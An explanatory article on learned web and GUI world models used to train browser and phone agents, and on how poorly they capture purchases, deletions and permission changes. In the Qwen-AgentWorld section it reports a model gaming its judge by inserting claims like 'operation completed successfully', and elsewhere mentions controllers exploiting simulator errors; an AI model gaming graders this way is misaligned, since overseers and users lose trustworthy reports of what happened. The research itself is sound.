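# Learned web and GUI world models for training agents, and how well they represent consequential actions

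## What is a web world model, and which actions are consequential?

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser for a user. It reads a page, clicks or types, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. A web world model is a second trained model that takes a page and an action and predicts the page that would come next, so an agent can practise without the real website. The idea extends to other graphical user interfaces (GUIs), such as the windows, buttons and menus of phone apps and desktop programs, where the model predicts the next screen.

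Predicting what happens when an agent spends money is a different problem from predicting what happens when it opens a menu, but most of the published evidence on world models concerns general task success.

### One click at a checkout

Google's developer guide for its Computer Use tool breaks the agent's loop into four steps. The developer's application sends the model the task and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at a given point. The application carries out that action in a browser, then sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Because the application carries out the actions, it can send the page and the proposed click to a world model instead of a browser.

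Suppose a user has told an agent to buy a pair of walking shoes. The agent has put them in the basket and reached the checkout page of a shop that already holds the user's card. Many agents read such a page as an accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. A shortened, invented one might look like this:

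```
page "Checkout"
  12 heading "Review your order"
  15 text    "Walking shoes, size 42, quantity 1"
  18 text    "Deliver to: 14 Mill Lane"
  21 radio   "Visa ending 4417"  (selected)
  22 radio   "Use another card"
  26 text    "Total: 94.90"
  29 button  "Place order"
  31 link    "Back to basket"
```

The numbers let the agent name an element, so its next action can be "click 29". Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, chose this format as the main one for their world model because it works for web pages and other interfaces alike, carries a lot of information for its length and suits a language model. After the click, a good world model should predict something like this:

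```
page "Order confirmed"
   8 heading "Thank you for your order"
  10 text    "Order number 58213"
  11 text    "94.90 charged to Visa ending 4417"
  12 text    "Confirmation sent to your email address"
  14 link    "Track order"
  15 link    "Basket (0)"
```

The model can predict much of the next page from the checkout page, including the total, the card digits and the empty basket, but it has to invent the order number. The checkout page also doesn't show whether the click will work. Another customer may have bought the last pair a minute ago, or the bank may have blocked the card. The checkout page looks the same in all these cases, but the next page differs. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) formalizes this problem.

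A click on the real button also has effects that neither listing shows. The shop's server records an order and reduces its stock by one, a payment company moves money, and a warehouse worker gets a packing slip. None of this happens when a world model writes the second listing. This makes the model attractive for practice, but it also means that the agent can learn about the purchase only from the sentence "Thank you for your order."

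### The same thing in notation

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including the shop's stock records and the card's status at the bank. An *observation* is the part the agent can see at one step, such as an accessibility tree or a screenshot. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the full state and has to act on observations. The *policy* is the model that chooses the next action, given the task and what it has seen and done so far. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

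Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, write the process in a form that condenses to one line:

$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. $\mathcal{T}$ is the site's own rule for getting from one state to the next, and $\Omega$ picks out the visible part. The last expression is the world model: $p_\phi$ is a language model with trained parameters $\phi$, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the page it predicts. (It also receives some general instructions, which I leave out of the formula.)

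The real site computes the next page from $s_t$, which the world model never receives. The model has to predict the page from what was on the screen.

Research groups differ on the details. Xiao and colleagues give their model the whole session so far, which helps only if an earlier page carried a clue, such as "only 1 left". Ding and colleagues treat $\mathcal{T}$ as deterministic, whereas *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a search method for web agents, allows for chance because page content changes by itself. Allowing for chance seems closer to how an online shop behaves.

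### Why practise on predicted pages

World models have three uses. Developers can let an agent act inside one and use the resulting trajectories as training data, as Xiao and colleagues do. They can also use one as the environment for reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a score and is updated. DynaWeb works this way, and its world model supplies every page after the first in a simulated rollout. Finally, an agent working on a real task can use one for look-ahead, predicting the results of several candidate actions before it executes any.

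A live site returns the true next page, and actions on it have real consequences. A resettable sandbox is a self-hosted copy of a site that runs real code and can return to its starting state. It gives a true page with no outside consequences, but somebody has to build each copy. A world model can produce a plausible page for a site that nobody has copied.

Most of the reasons developers give for not training agents on live sites are practical. Xiao and colleagues list network latency, page loading times, rate limits and the barriers many sites put up against crawlers. Ding and colleagues add expense, and pages that fail or change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Both groups also cite irreversible accidents. *DynaWeb* gives unintended purchases, account modifications and data submissions as examples, and the lay summary of *WebWorld* gives the example of one wrong click submitting a real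 payment.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports how often one early browser agent had such accidents. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the agent on 100 prompts similar to expected user tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and the agent is old, so the rate is a poor guide to current systems. But at that rate, 10,000 practice runs on live sites would cause about 500 of these more serious errors, and reinforcement learning can easily require that many runs.

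### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action affects something outside the page, such as a server or another person, is hard or impossible to undo, and has effects that are mostly not visible on the page. Clicking "Place order" has all three properties, while opening a drop-down menu has none.

**An effect beyond the page.** Dihan and colleagues divide the state of a web environment into a temporary part (page elements, scroll position, open tabs) and a persistent part (server data, cookies, browser storage). They call an action safe if it changes only the temporary part and destructive if it changes the persistent part. Before a click, their method treats buttons and the Enter key as possibly destructive unless the button's label is something like "back" or "search". After the click, it checks the type of request the browser sent. A GET request normally just retrieves data,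 while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change something on the server.

This test is useful, but it counts too many actions as consequential. Adding shoes to a basket often sends a POST request, even though one more click removes them. The test also can't be applied inside a world model, where the agent's click sends no request.

**Difficulty of undoing it.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state: the state was recorded in full, whoever acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The shoe order may well meet the first, since the shop keeps its data. It fails the second if a refund needs the shop's approval, and the third once the warehouse has packed the box. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a refund or delete function may not deal with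 all the consequences.

Pressing the browser's back button does not undo a destructive action. After the agent takes such an action, the search method of Dihan and colleagues marks every earlier page as invalid and restarts from the current one, because the earlier pages may no longer match the data on the server.

Many actions fall between "trivial to undo" and "impossible" to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: reversible actions, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form; compensatable ones, such as sending a mistaken notification that a cancellation message can follow; and irreversible ones, such as completing a financial settlement. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, worked with 12 experts on a finer scheme for phone apps and found that reversibility depends heavily on timing. For example, a customer can cancel an order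 before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action and treats drafts as fully reversible, and moving funds and altering permissions as irreversible. An administrator can switch a permission back, but whoever used the access in the meantime has already read the files, so the outsider requirement applies here too.

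People disagree about these grades, so any count of irreversible actions in a dataset will depend a good deal on who labeled them. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators labeling recorded phone actions agreed on reversibility in 55.5% of cases and on the overall level of impact in 95.0%. Waghmare and Sufi had a co-author review draft ratings for 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system; 75 of the final ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher.

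Ding and colleagues observe that a page often stays highly similar after an action because the action alters only part of it. For a consequential action, that part can be tiny. When a document's sharing setting changes from "Private" to "Anyone with the link", every other line stays the same. Sometimes the screen doesn't reliably show the effect at all. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phone app that turns off a garden watering system, where a failed command may go unnoticed until the water bill arrives. A checkout is a milder case because the whole page changes, but the confirmation is still only the shop's report of a charge made elsewhere.

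The main kinds of consequential action compare as follows.

| Action | Effect beyond the page | What undoing it takes | What the page shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The shop records an order and money moves | Cancelling in time, or returning the goods | A confirmation message |
| Deletion | The server drops a record or an account | A recycle bin, a call to customer service, or nothing works | One row fewer in a list |
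| Form submission | A company or public office receives the data | Asking the recipient to discard or correct it | A thank-you line |
| Message | Another person reads it | Retraction within minutes in some apps, and a reader still remembers | One new line in a conversation |
| Permission change | Other people or programs gain access | Revoking the access, which does not recall what they copied | One altered word in a menu |

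Companies that sell computer-use agents have similar lists of consequential actions. OpenAI tells developers to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, a data transfer, a destructive change or anything else that would be hard to reverse. Google's categories include payments, messages, changes to data and accepting legal terms, and xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* lists permission changes. One of Google's sample instructions tells the agent to fill in everything and stop just before the final "Send" or "Confirm Purchase", which treats only the last click as consequential. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, even before the form is submitted.

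### The benchmarks

Research on these models repeatedly uses four test sets, including WebArena and WebVoyager. Ding and colleagues describe WebArena as having 812 tasks on five websites in four application domains. The sites are simulated and run on the researchers' own server, so WebArena is a sandbox that can be reset, and an agent can place an order without anyone paying. WebVoyager has 643 open-ended tasks on 15 commonly used live websites, where an order would be real.

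MiniWob++ is much simpler. It consists of roughly a hundred miniature web pages, each with a short task such as pressing a particular button, picking a date or filling in a login form, and none of the pages is connected to a real service. AndroidWorld has 116 phone tasks in 20 Android apps running on an emulator. It scores an attempt by inspecting the data stored on the device, so a task to delete a calendar event counts as done only if the event is gone from the calendar's records.

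## How did reinforcement learning come to train agents inside learned models?

Ding and colleagues based DynaWeb on Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990 and 1991. Sutton's agents walked through small mazes, and his world model was a table that recorded what had happened so far.

### Dyna

An agent that learns only by trial and error uses each experience once. Dyna also stores the experience in a model and learns from it again. The loop described by Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, comes down to four steps:

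1. The agent takes an action in the real environment and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates its policy from that experience.
3. It updates the world model with the same experience.
4. It picks a state and an action, takes the next state and reward from the model instead of the environment, and updates the policy exactly as in step 2. It does this $k$ times and returns to step 1.

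In the version called Dyna-Q, the policy is a table. For each state $x$ and action $a$ it holds a value $Q(x,a)$, an estimate of the reward that follows, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. After moving from $x$ to $y$ and receiving reward $r$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(y,a') - Q(x,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\beta$ sets how far the entry moves towards its new estimate. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

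Take an invented shop with three pages: a product page, a basket and a checkout. Reaching the order confirmation earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. All values start at 0, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent stumbles through one real purchase. "Add to basket" and "Go to checkout" stay at 0, because the pages they lead to had no value yet. "Place order" rises to 1. Two simulated steps then carry the reward backwards:

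| After | "Add to basket" | "Go to checkout" | "Place order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real purchase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A simulated "Go to checkout" | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| A simulated "Add to basket" | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Without step 4, the agent would need three real purchases to reach the last row. Sutton's system picks its simulated steps at random, so it would usually need more than two, but they require only computation. A weakness of the example is that the model has recorded one order, which succeeded, so every simulated order succeeds until a real card is declined.

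Sutton tested his agent in a 6-by-9 maze with a reward of 1 at the goal. With 100 simulated steps per real step, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it already had a policy for a large part of the maze, while an agent without simulation had learned only the last move before the goal.

He also changed the maze during training. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the Dyna-Q agents found the detour after about 800 steps, because real experience had corrected the model. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, the only agent to find it was one that received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. On a live website, the same bonus would eventually lead an agent to click "Delete account" because it had not tried that action recently.

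In the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton already allows for models that are often incorrect. But his experiments assumed that the agent could see the full state and that there were few enough states to list in a table.

### Simulating in a compressed representation

A table cannot hold every possible screen image, so *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) splits the agent into three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers. A memory network takes the current list, the action and a summary of what came before, and predicts a range of possible next lists. A very small controller chooses the action.

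Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulation of a scenario in the game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs. The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 games of random play, and the memory network also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame. Together, the two networks could simulate the game without the game program. Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the simulation because earlier controllers had exploited its errors. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that counts as solving the task.

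Simulating in a compressed representation takes little computation because the model doesn't have to render images, but compression discards detail. The Doom model, for example, did not keep the number of monsters right. This mattered little to an agent dodging fireballs, but on a document's sharing page the lost detail could be the word that shows who has access.

PlaNet, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, improved the prediction step. "Latent" here means compressed. PlaNet's state has two parts:

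$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

The model computes $h_t$ from the previous step without randomness and uses it as memory. It draws $s_t$ at random, so the same past can lead to different futures. In an online shop, $h_t$ could carry the basket's contents from page to page, while $s_t$ could represent whether the bank accepts the card. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both parts, because a purely random model loses information over several steps and a purely deterministic one can represent only one future.

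PlaNet chooses actions by planning, without a policy network. At each step it samples many action sequences, predicts the total reward of each, narrows the search around the best ones and repeats. It then executes only the next action and plans again from the new observation.

Planning like this at every step takes a lot of computation. Dreamer, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, uses the same kind of model to train a policy that can act directly. Each simulated trajectory starts from the compressed version of a real past moment and runs for a fixed number of steps $H$. A second network, the value model $v$, estimates the reward still to come after the simulation stops. The simplest form of the estimate is

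$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^{H}\, v(s_{t+H})$$

and Dreamer averages such estimates over different lengths. The last term does the job that the 0.9 did in the shop table, telling the agent that a place is worth reaching before any reward arrives. On 20 simulated control tasks Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps of real experience, against 332 for PlaNet. The best method without a world model reached 786 after 100 million.

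*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a later version that used one configuration for more than 150 tasks and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. DreamerV3 kept playing the real game while it learned, whereas the later Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, chose this harder setting because a partly trained agent is often unsafe to run in fields such as robotics. The same argument applies against letting agents practise purchases on live sites.

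Dreamer 4's policy first learns to imitate the recorded players, then improves by reinforcement learning inside the model, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated behaviour. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds this way, a task that requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### Short simulations from real starting points

Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, dealt with this by cutting the simulation short. Many methods at the time started every simulation at the beginning of the task, so a long task required a long simulation. Their method, model-based policy optimization, uses what they call a *branched rollout*:

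1. Train the model on all real experience so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
3. Pick a stored real state at random and let the current policy act from there for $k$ simulated steps. Repeat this many times.
4. Update the policy on the simulated steps, and go back to step 2. Retrain the model from time to time.

Dyna is roughly the case $k = 1$. With a larger $k$, the current policy can try a short sequence of its own actions, and the model has to stay accurate for only those few steps rather than for a full-length simulation.

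On a simulated four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as the comparable method without a model did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, gradually lengthening the simulations from 1 step to 15 worked best. Single-step simulations kept much of the benefit, while 200-step simulations did worse and 500-step simulations were too inaccurate to learn from.

Branching is particularly useful for consequential actions on the web. If a recorded session reaches a checkout on its ninth page, a developer can start simulations there, so the world model doesn't have to generate the first eight pages. The agent can practise deciding whether to buy on a page with a real total and delivery address. But the recording has to include a checkout, and the world model still has to predict the page after the agent's click.

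### When the simulator is a language model

All these models learned one environment at a time from that environment's data. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), by Hao and colleagues (2023), connected the older work to language models. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how RAP's language model reads a state and an action in words and writes the next state. For example, if block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and the action is to move A onto C, the model writes that A is now on C and that B and C are on the table. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. RAP is closer to PlaNet than to Dreamer because it uses the predictions to choose actions, not to train a policy.

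The first web world models, WMA and WebDreamer, appeared in late 2024 and used predictions to choose an agent's next action. In 2025 other groups used world models to write example trajectories for supervised training. DynaWeb, which followed in January 2026, claims to be the first system to use simulated web rollouts for online reinforcement learning, in which the current policy generates the rollouts and learns from their outcomes.

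DynaWeb uses branched rollouts. Ding and colleagues start each one from a page chosen at random from recorded sessions, often partway through a task, and simulate at most five steps. Unlike Dyna, DynaWeb does not correct its world model with new real experience while the agent trains. Ding and colleagues train the model once, beforehand, on recorded sessions, whereas Sutton's agents corrected theirs from experience when he blocked their path. Correcting DynaWeb's model on purchases would require making real purchases.

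A language model predicts pages as text, so the policy can read a predicted page as it would read a real one. A person can read it too, and check whether the total on the confirmation page matches the checkout. But text predictions lack the hidden memory that PlaNet and Dreamer carry from step to step. DynaWeb's world model receives only the current page, so if a predicted page leaves out the delivery address, the model has no record of the address when it writes the next page.

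Pretraining supplies knowledge that older world models lacked. In Sutton's Dyna-Q agents, the model predicted that an untried action would change nothing and earn no reward. A language model's training data presumably includes many descriptions of online shopping, so the model can predict that "Place order" on a particular shop's site leads to a thank-you page without training on recorded orders from that shop.

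Ding and colleagues tested how useful such general knowledge is by replacing their trained world model with the same language model without the extra training. The table gives the success rates of the resulting agents and of the agents they started from.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Trained with the general model | Trained with the web-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 15.8% | 20.9% | 31.0% |
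| WebVoyager | 28.9% | 28.6% | 35.4% |

(The last figure is 38.7% in their main results.) General knowledge alone left the agent's performance on live websites about the same. Half of the training trajectories were real expert sessions, so the gains don't come from simulation alone. These averages also don't show how well the simulator handles a checkout.

The source of the reward has changed as well.

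| System | Date | What the model predicts | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | 1990–91 | The next square in a maze | The maze, which pays 1 at the goal |
| *World Models*, Doom | 2018 | The next compressed frame, and whether the player dies | The number of steps survived |
| PlaNet and Dreamer | From 2018 | The next compressed state | A predictor trained on rewards from the environment |
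| Branched rollouts | 2019 | The next physical state of a simulated robot | A predictor trained on rewards from the environment |
| DynaWeb | 2026 | The next page, as text | A model's judgement of whether the agent completed the task |

In earlier systems, the reward either came from the environment or imitated signals from it. DynaWeb's judging model scores each finished simulated session 1 or 0 based only on the predicted pages. If the world model predicts a "Thank you for your order" page after a payment that a real bank would have refused, the agent will probably receive a 1.

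## How does a world model learn to predict the next page or screen?

Nearly all training records for these models contain a screen, an action and the screen that followed. Given the screen and the action, some models learn to produce the whole next page as text, while others produce a description of the change, a picture, code that a browser turns into a picture, or a list of numbers not meant for people to read. The type of output affects which mistakes training corrects, and whether a person can tell from the prediction that the agent has bought or deleted something.

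### The whole next page

WebWorld, the model by Xiao and colleagues, writes out the complete next page. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. Training raises the probability of the page that really followed, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid I, o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

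averaged over the recorded sessions. $I$ is a general instruction, and the terms after it are the session so far. The log-probability of a page is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

On the invented checkout page, the most important thing to predict after a click on "Place order" is the heading of the next page. Suppose that 97 of 100 recorded clicks on checkouts like this one led to "Thank you for your order" and three led to "Payment declined". The loss is lowest when the model gives the two headings probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Sampling from these probabilities produces a declined payment about three times in a hundred, but always choosing the most likely heading never produces one. If the recordings contain no declined payments, this training pushes their probability towards zero.

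A full-page prediction can show details of a purchase such as the amount, the address and any error message, but not the shop's reduced stock, because no recorded page contained it.

Xiao and colleagues also train the model on other page formats. A program converts each recorded accessibility tree into HTML, XML, Markdown or the notation of Playwright, a browser automation tool. This makes the model more flexible, but the HTML version adds no information to the tree. It has no scripts and none of the site's original code, so the model can't learn from it what request a button sends to the server.

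The main training stage makes one pass over 1.06 million examples, about half of which are chat, question answering and written descriptions rather than sequences of pages. A short second stage uses about 1,000 examples in which the model first reasons about the page's structure, the user's intention and the likely changes, then writes the next page. For the smallest model, the main stage took four days on 16 GPUs and the second took about two hours on eight. Training on 1,000 reasoning examples gave slightly better predictions than training on 500, 2,000 or 10,000.

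The second stage also cut average output length by about 49%. Xiao and colleagues think the model learned to leave out redundant material and keep the essential changes. This probably helps on most pages. On a checkout page, though, the model might omit the delivery address because it hasn't changed, even though an agent checking its order would need it.

### Only the change

Predicting full pages works less well when an action changes very little. Suppose a document's sharing page has 1,000 tokens and the click changes one of them, from "Private" to "Public". A model that copies the old page gets 999 tokens right and is wrong only about who can open the document. If it gave "Public" a probability of 1%, the mistake adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to the loss. A click that opens an unfamiliar news article of 1,000 tokens, at an average loss of 1 per token, adds 1,000. Training on both pages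 therefore gains far more from better guesses about the article. (The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is real.)

Ding and colleagues describe this problem as low information gain, and they train DynaWeb's world model on a shorter target. Their method has three steps:

1. A general language model receives the old page, the action and the real next page, and writes a description of the changes along with the reasoning that leads to it.
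2. The world model learns to produce the same reasoning $r$ and description $\Delta$ from the old page and the action alone, by minimizing $-\sum \log p_\phi(r, \Delta \mid I, o_t, a_t)$.
3. In use, the world model writes a description and then applies it to the old page to produce the new one. It has no special training for this last part and relies on its general ability to follow instructions.

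For the sharing page, the target is now one sentence, such as "Access changes from Private to Public", and a model that copies the old page gets it wrong. For the checkout, the output might begin like this:

```
[Web state changes]
The shop accepts the order. A confirmation page replaces the
checkout and shows an order number and the amount charged to
the Visa card. The basket is now empty.
```

[Next page accessibility tree]
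page "Order confirmed"
   8 heading "Thank you for your order"
   ...
```

The description states the consequence, so a developer could search thousands of simulated sessions for "charged" or "deleted" without comparing pages. But the general model that wrote the training descriptions had only the two pages as input. It can write "the shop accepts the order" based on a thank-you heading, even if no money moved.

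This format also suits purchases less well than permission changes. Clicking "Place order" replaces the whole page, as do about 36% of the actions in DynaWeb's evaluation data, so little of the old page is left to edit. The description above doesn't give the amount, so the world model has to find 94.90 on the old page and put it in the right place on the new one, which it was never trained to do. DynaWeb's instructions also allow the model to drop elements that the agent is unlikely to use if the page is too long.

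### Grading the predictions

WebWorld and the world model in DynaWeb learn only by imitating examples. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, adds a training stage that scores the model's own predictions. Its model covers seven types of environment: tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting language models to other programs), web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. It predicts text in all seven, and for the three with a screen, that text is a structured description of the interface.

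In **continued pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token in recorded interactions and in professional texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The Qwen team included the professional texts because, for example, simulating a hospital's information system requires medical knowledge.

Many replies from software just repeat the request, so the team leaves most of their tokens out of the loss. It compares the set of words in the action, $A$, with the set in the reply, $O$:

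$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|O \setminus A|}{|O|}$$

If overlap is at least 70% and novelty is below 30%, the reply counts as an echo and only 5% of its tokens enter the loss. If a short reply is mostly new words, all of its tokens enter the loss.

By my reading, this rule would make training give more weight to refused purchases than to successful ones whose confirmation repeats the order. Suppose an agent orders through a tool call with the words "place_order, item, walking, shoes, size, 42, quantity, 1", and the reply repeats all of them except "place_order" and adds "status, confirmed". Overlap is 7 out of 8 and novelty is 2 out of 9, so the confirmation counts as an echo and the model learns very little from it. The reply "card declined" is all new words, so it counts in full.

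On a website, the rule does almost nothing about copying. The two words in the action "click 29" rarely appear on the next page, so almost the whole page counts as new, even if only one word has changed from the previous page.

In supervised tuning, the model learns to reason before it predicts. A general reasoning model makes three attempts at each example, a judging model picks the best, and the team discards the example if the best attempt scores too low. The team kept 7,094 of 10,250 examples.

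**Reinforcement learning.** A judging model grades each of the world model's predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is the average grade multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some examples, a program also checks the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. Training combines the judge's grades and the program's checks at a ratio of 9 to 1.

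Suppose the model predicts a confirmation page that is correct except for the total. If the judge gives it 3 for factuality and 5 for each of the other four grades, it scores 23 out of 25. A program that compared the predicted total with the real one would give it 0, which reflects much better how serious the error is for a user. Factuality improved the most during this stage, by 11.3%, but remained the lowest of the five grades throughout.

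The model also learned to exploit the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its grades. On a predicted payment page, an agent would take that phrase as proof of payment. The team responded by using the checking programs, setting stricter rules for content with only one correct answer, and passing only the predicted reply to the judge.

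Before training, the Qwen team also removed recorded steps on phones, websites and desktops after which the screen showed no effective change. Most came from slow systems or networks, and they would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. WebWorld filters its data the same way. But this also removes steps where the click really had no effect, such as when a "Place order" button does nothing because the customer hasn't ticked the terms and conditions. A world model trained without these steps will probably predict too rarely that a click had no effect.

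### Pictures and sketches of the screen

A list of page elements omits most of what a screen looks like, including where things are. ViMo instead generates the next phone screenshot. *MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) credits ViMo with pioneering image-based prediction for user interfaces, but says it takes a lot of computation and struggles with fine detail. Xiao and colleagues rejected images because image generators often blur small text or make it up. This is a serious defect for consequential actions, because the amount, the recipient and the warning are usually small text.

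*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits prediction between two models. The system is built for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where deleting content can be irreversible. A vision-language model takes the current screenshot and an action and describes in words how the screen will change, much as in DynaWeb. An image-editing model then edits the screenshot to match the description. The vision-language model is first trained on descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from pairs of real screenshots. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that a judge finds correct and penalizes those much longer or shorter than the reference.

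Guan and colleagues tested the predictions by having four agents use them to choose between candidate actions. The table shows the task scores of two of these agents.

| Agent | No prediction | Text only | Picture only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.407 | 0.365 |

An agent given both the text and the picture predictions mostly scored lower than it did with the picture alone. Guan and colleagues suggest that the text sometimes contradicted the picture, or that the errors in the two added up.

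They also conclude that agents benefit more from structural information, such as whether a menu has opened, than from visual precision. Their main evidence is that agents did better with pictures from their model than with those from a strong commercial image generator. This evidence is fairly weak because the differences are small, and because all four agents did better with the picture than with the text, although the text also describes the structure.

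The conclusion may not hold for consequential actions, even if it holds for general office tasks. The dialogs "Delete 3 slides?" and "Delete 30 slides?" have the same structure. An agent that knows only that a confirmation dialog has opened can't tell whether confirming would delete a few slides or most of a presentation.

MobileDreamer's world model predicts a sketch, which takes less computation than a picture and keeps the layout. The sketch is a text listing of the screen's elements, each with a type, its text and the corners of the box it occupies. The total at the checkout could become

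```
label=text; text="Total: 94.90"; bbox=[40,610,330,660]
```

Ordinary token-by-token training treats a sketch as wrong if it lists the right elements in a different order, or places a box one pixel too far to the left. Cao and colleagues therefore pair each predicted element $\hat e$ with a real one $e$ in the way that gives the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair is

$$C(\hat e, e) = \lambda_1\,(1 - \text{IoU}) + \lambda_2\,(-\log \hat p(\text{label})) + \lambda_3\,(1 - \cos(\phi(\hat\tau), \phi(\tau)))$$

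IoU is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The second term is small when the model gives the right type a high probability. In the third term, $\phi$ turns the texts $\hat\tau$ and $\tau$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are. Training minimizes the average loss over the pairs plus a fraction of the ordinary token loss.

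This is sensible for finding buttons, but it penalizes wrong amounts of money only lightly. "Total: 94.90" and "Total: 949.00" probably have very similar representations, so the third term would be small. The average also covers only elements that have a partner. If the real screen has a "Payment declined" banner and the prediction leaves it out, this part of the loss need not increase. Only the token loss would correct either mistake.

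### Code that a browser can draw

Code2World predicts the next phone screen as HTML, which a browser draws. Letters are sharp because the browser renders them from text. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page in an Android app, and the model writes HTML that renders as the checkout sheet. The agent can see the price and the payment button in their places. The button isn't connected to a shop, so when the agent taps it, the model only predicts another screen.

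Xu, Huang and colleagues compared this format with three others on phone apps in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026). They had two large language models label each recorded transition with a description of the change, a description of the full next screen and HTML code for that screen. They then trained a separate model to predict each of these, and another to generate the next screenshot directly.

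A judging model scored both kinds of text, giving up to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 12.5 out of 15 when it described the change and 8.1 when it described the full screen. General-purpose models showed the same gap. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a full description contains far more that could be wrong. Xu and colleagues also note that a description of the change can't convey a completely new page, while a full description gives every element equal weight, which makes the important ones hard to pick out. Describing the change therefore suits an action such as changing a permission, and describing the full screen suits a purchase.

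The next table compares the image-based models on the Code2World benchmark, with scores out of 100.

| Measure | Generated screenshot | Code2World | Code model by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result follows from the action | 79.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| The result reveals which action came before | 81.0 | 88.6 | 94.6 |
| Elements match the real screen | 32.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Layout matches the real screen | 34.1 | 70.3 | 81.4 |
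| Overall visual similarity | 82.2 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

The generated screenshots look about as much like the real ones as Code2World's do, but their individual elements are much less accurate. A developer glancing at a predicted checkout page might approve it even though the total is illegible. Code can't reproduce photographs, though, and a model that writes it uses much of its output on markup.

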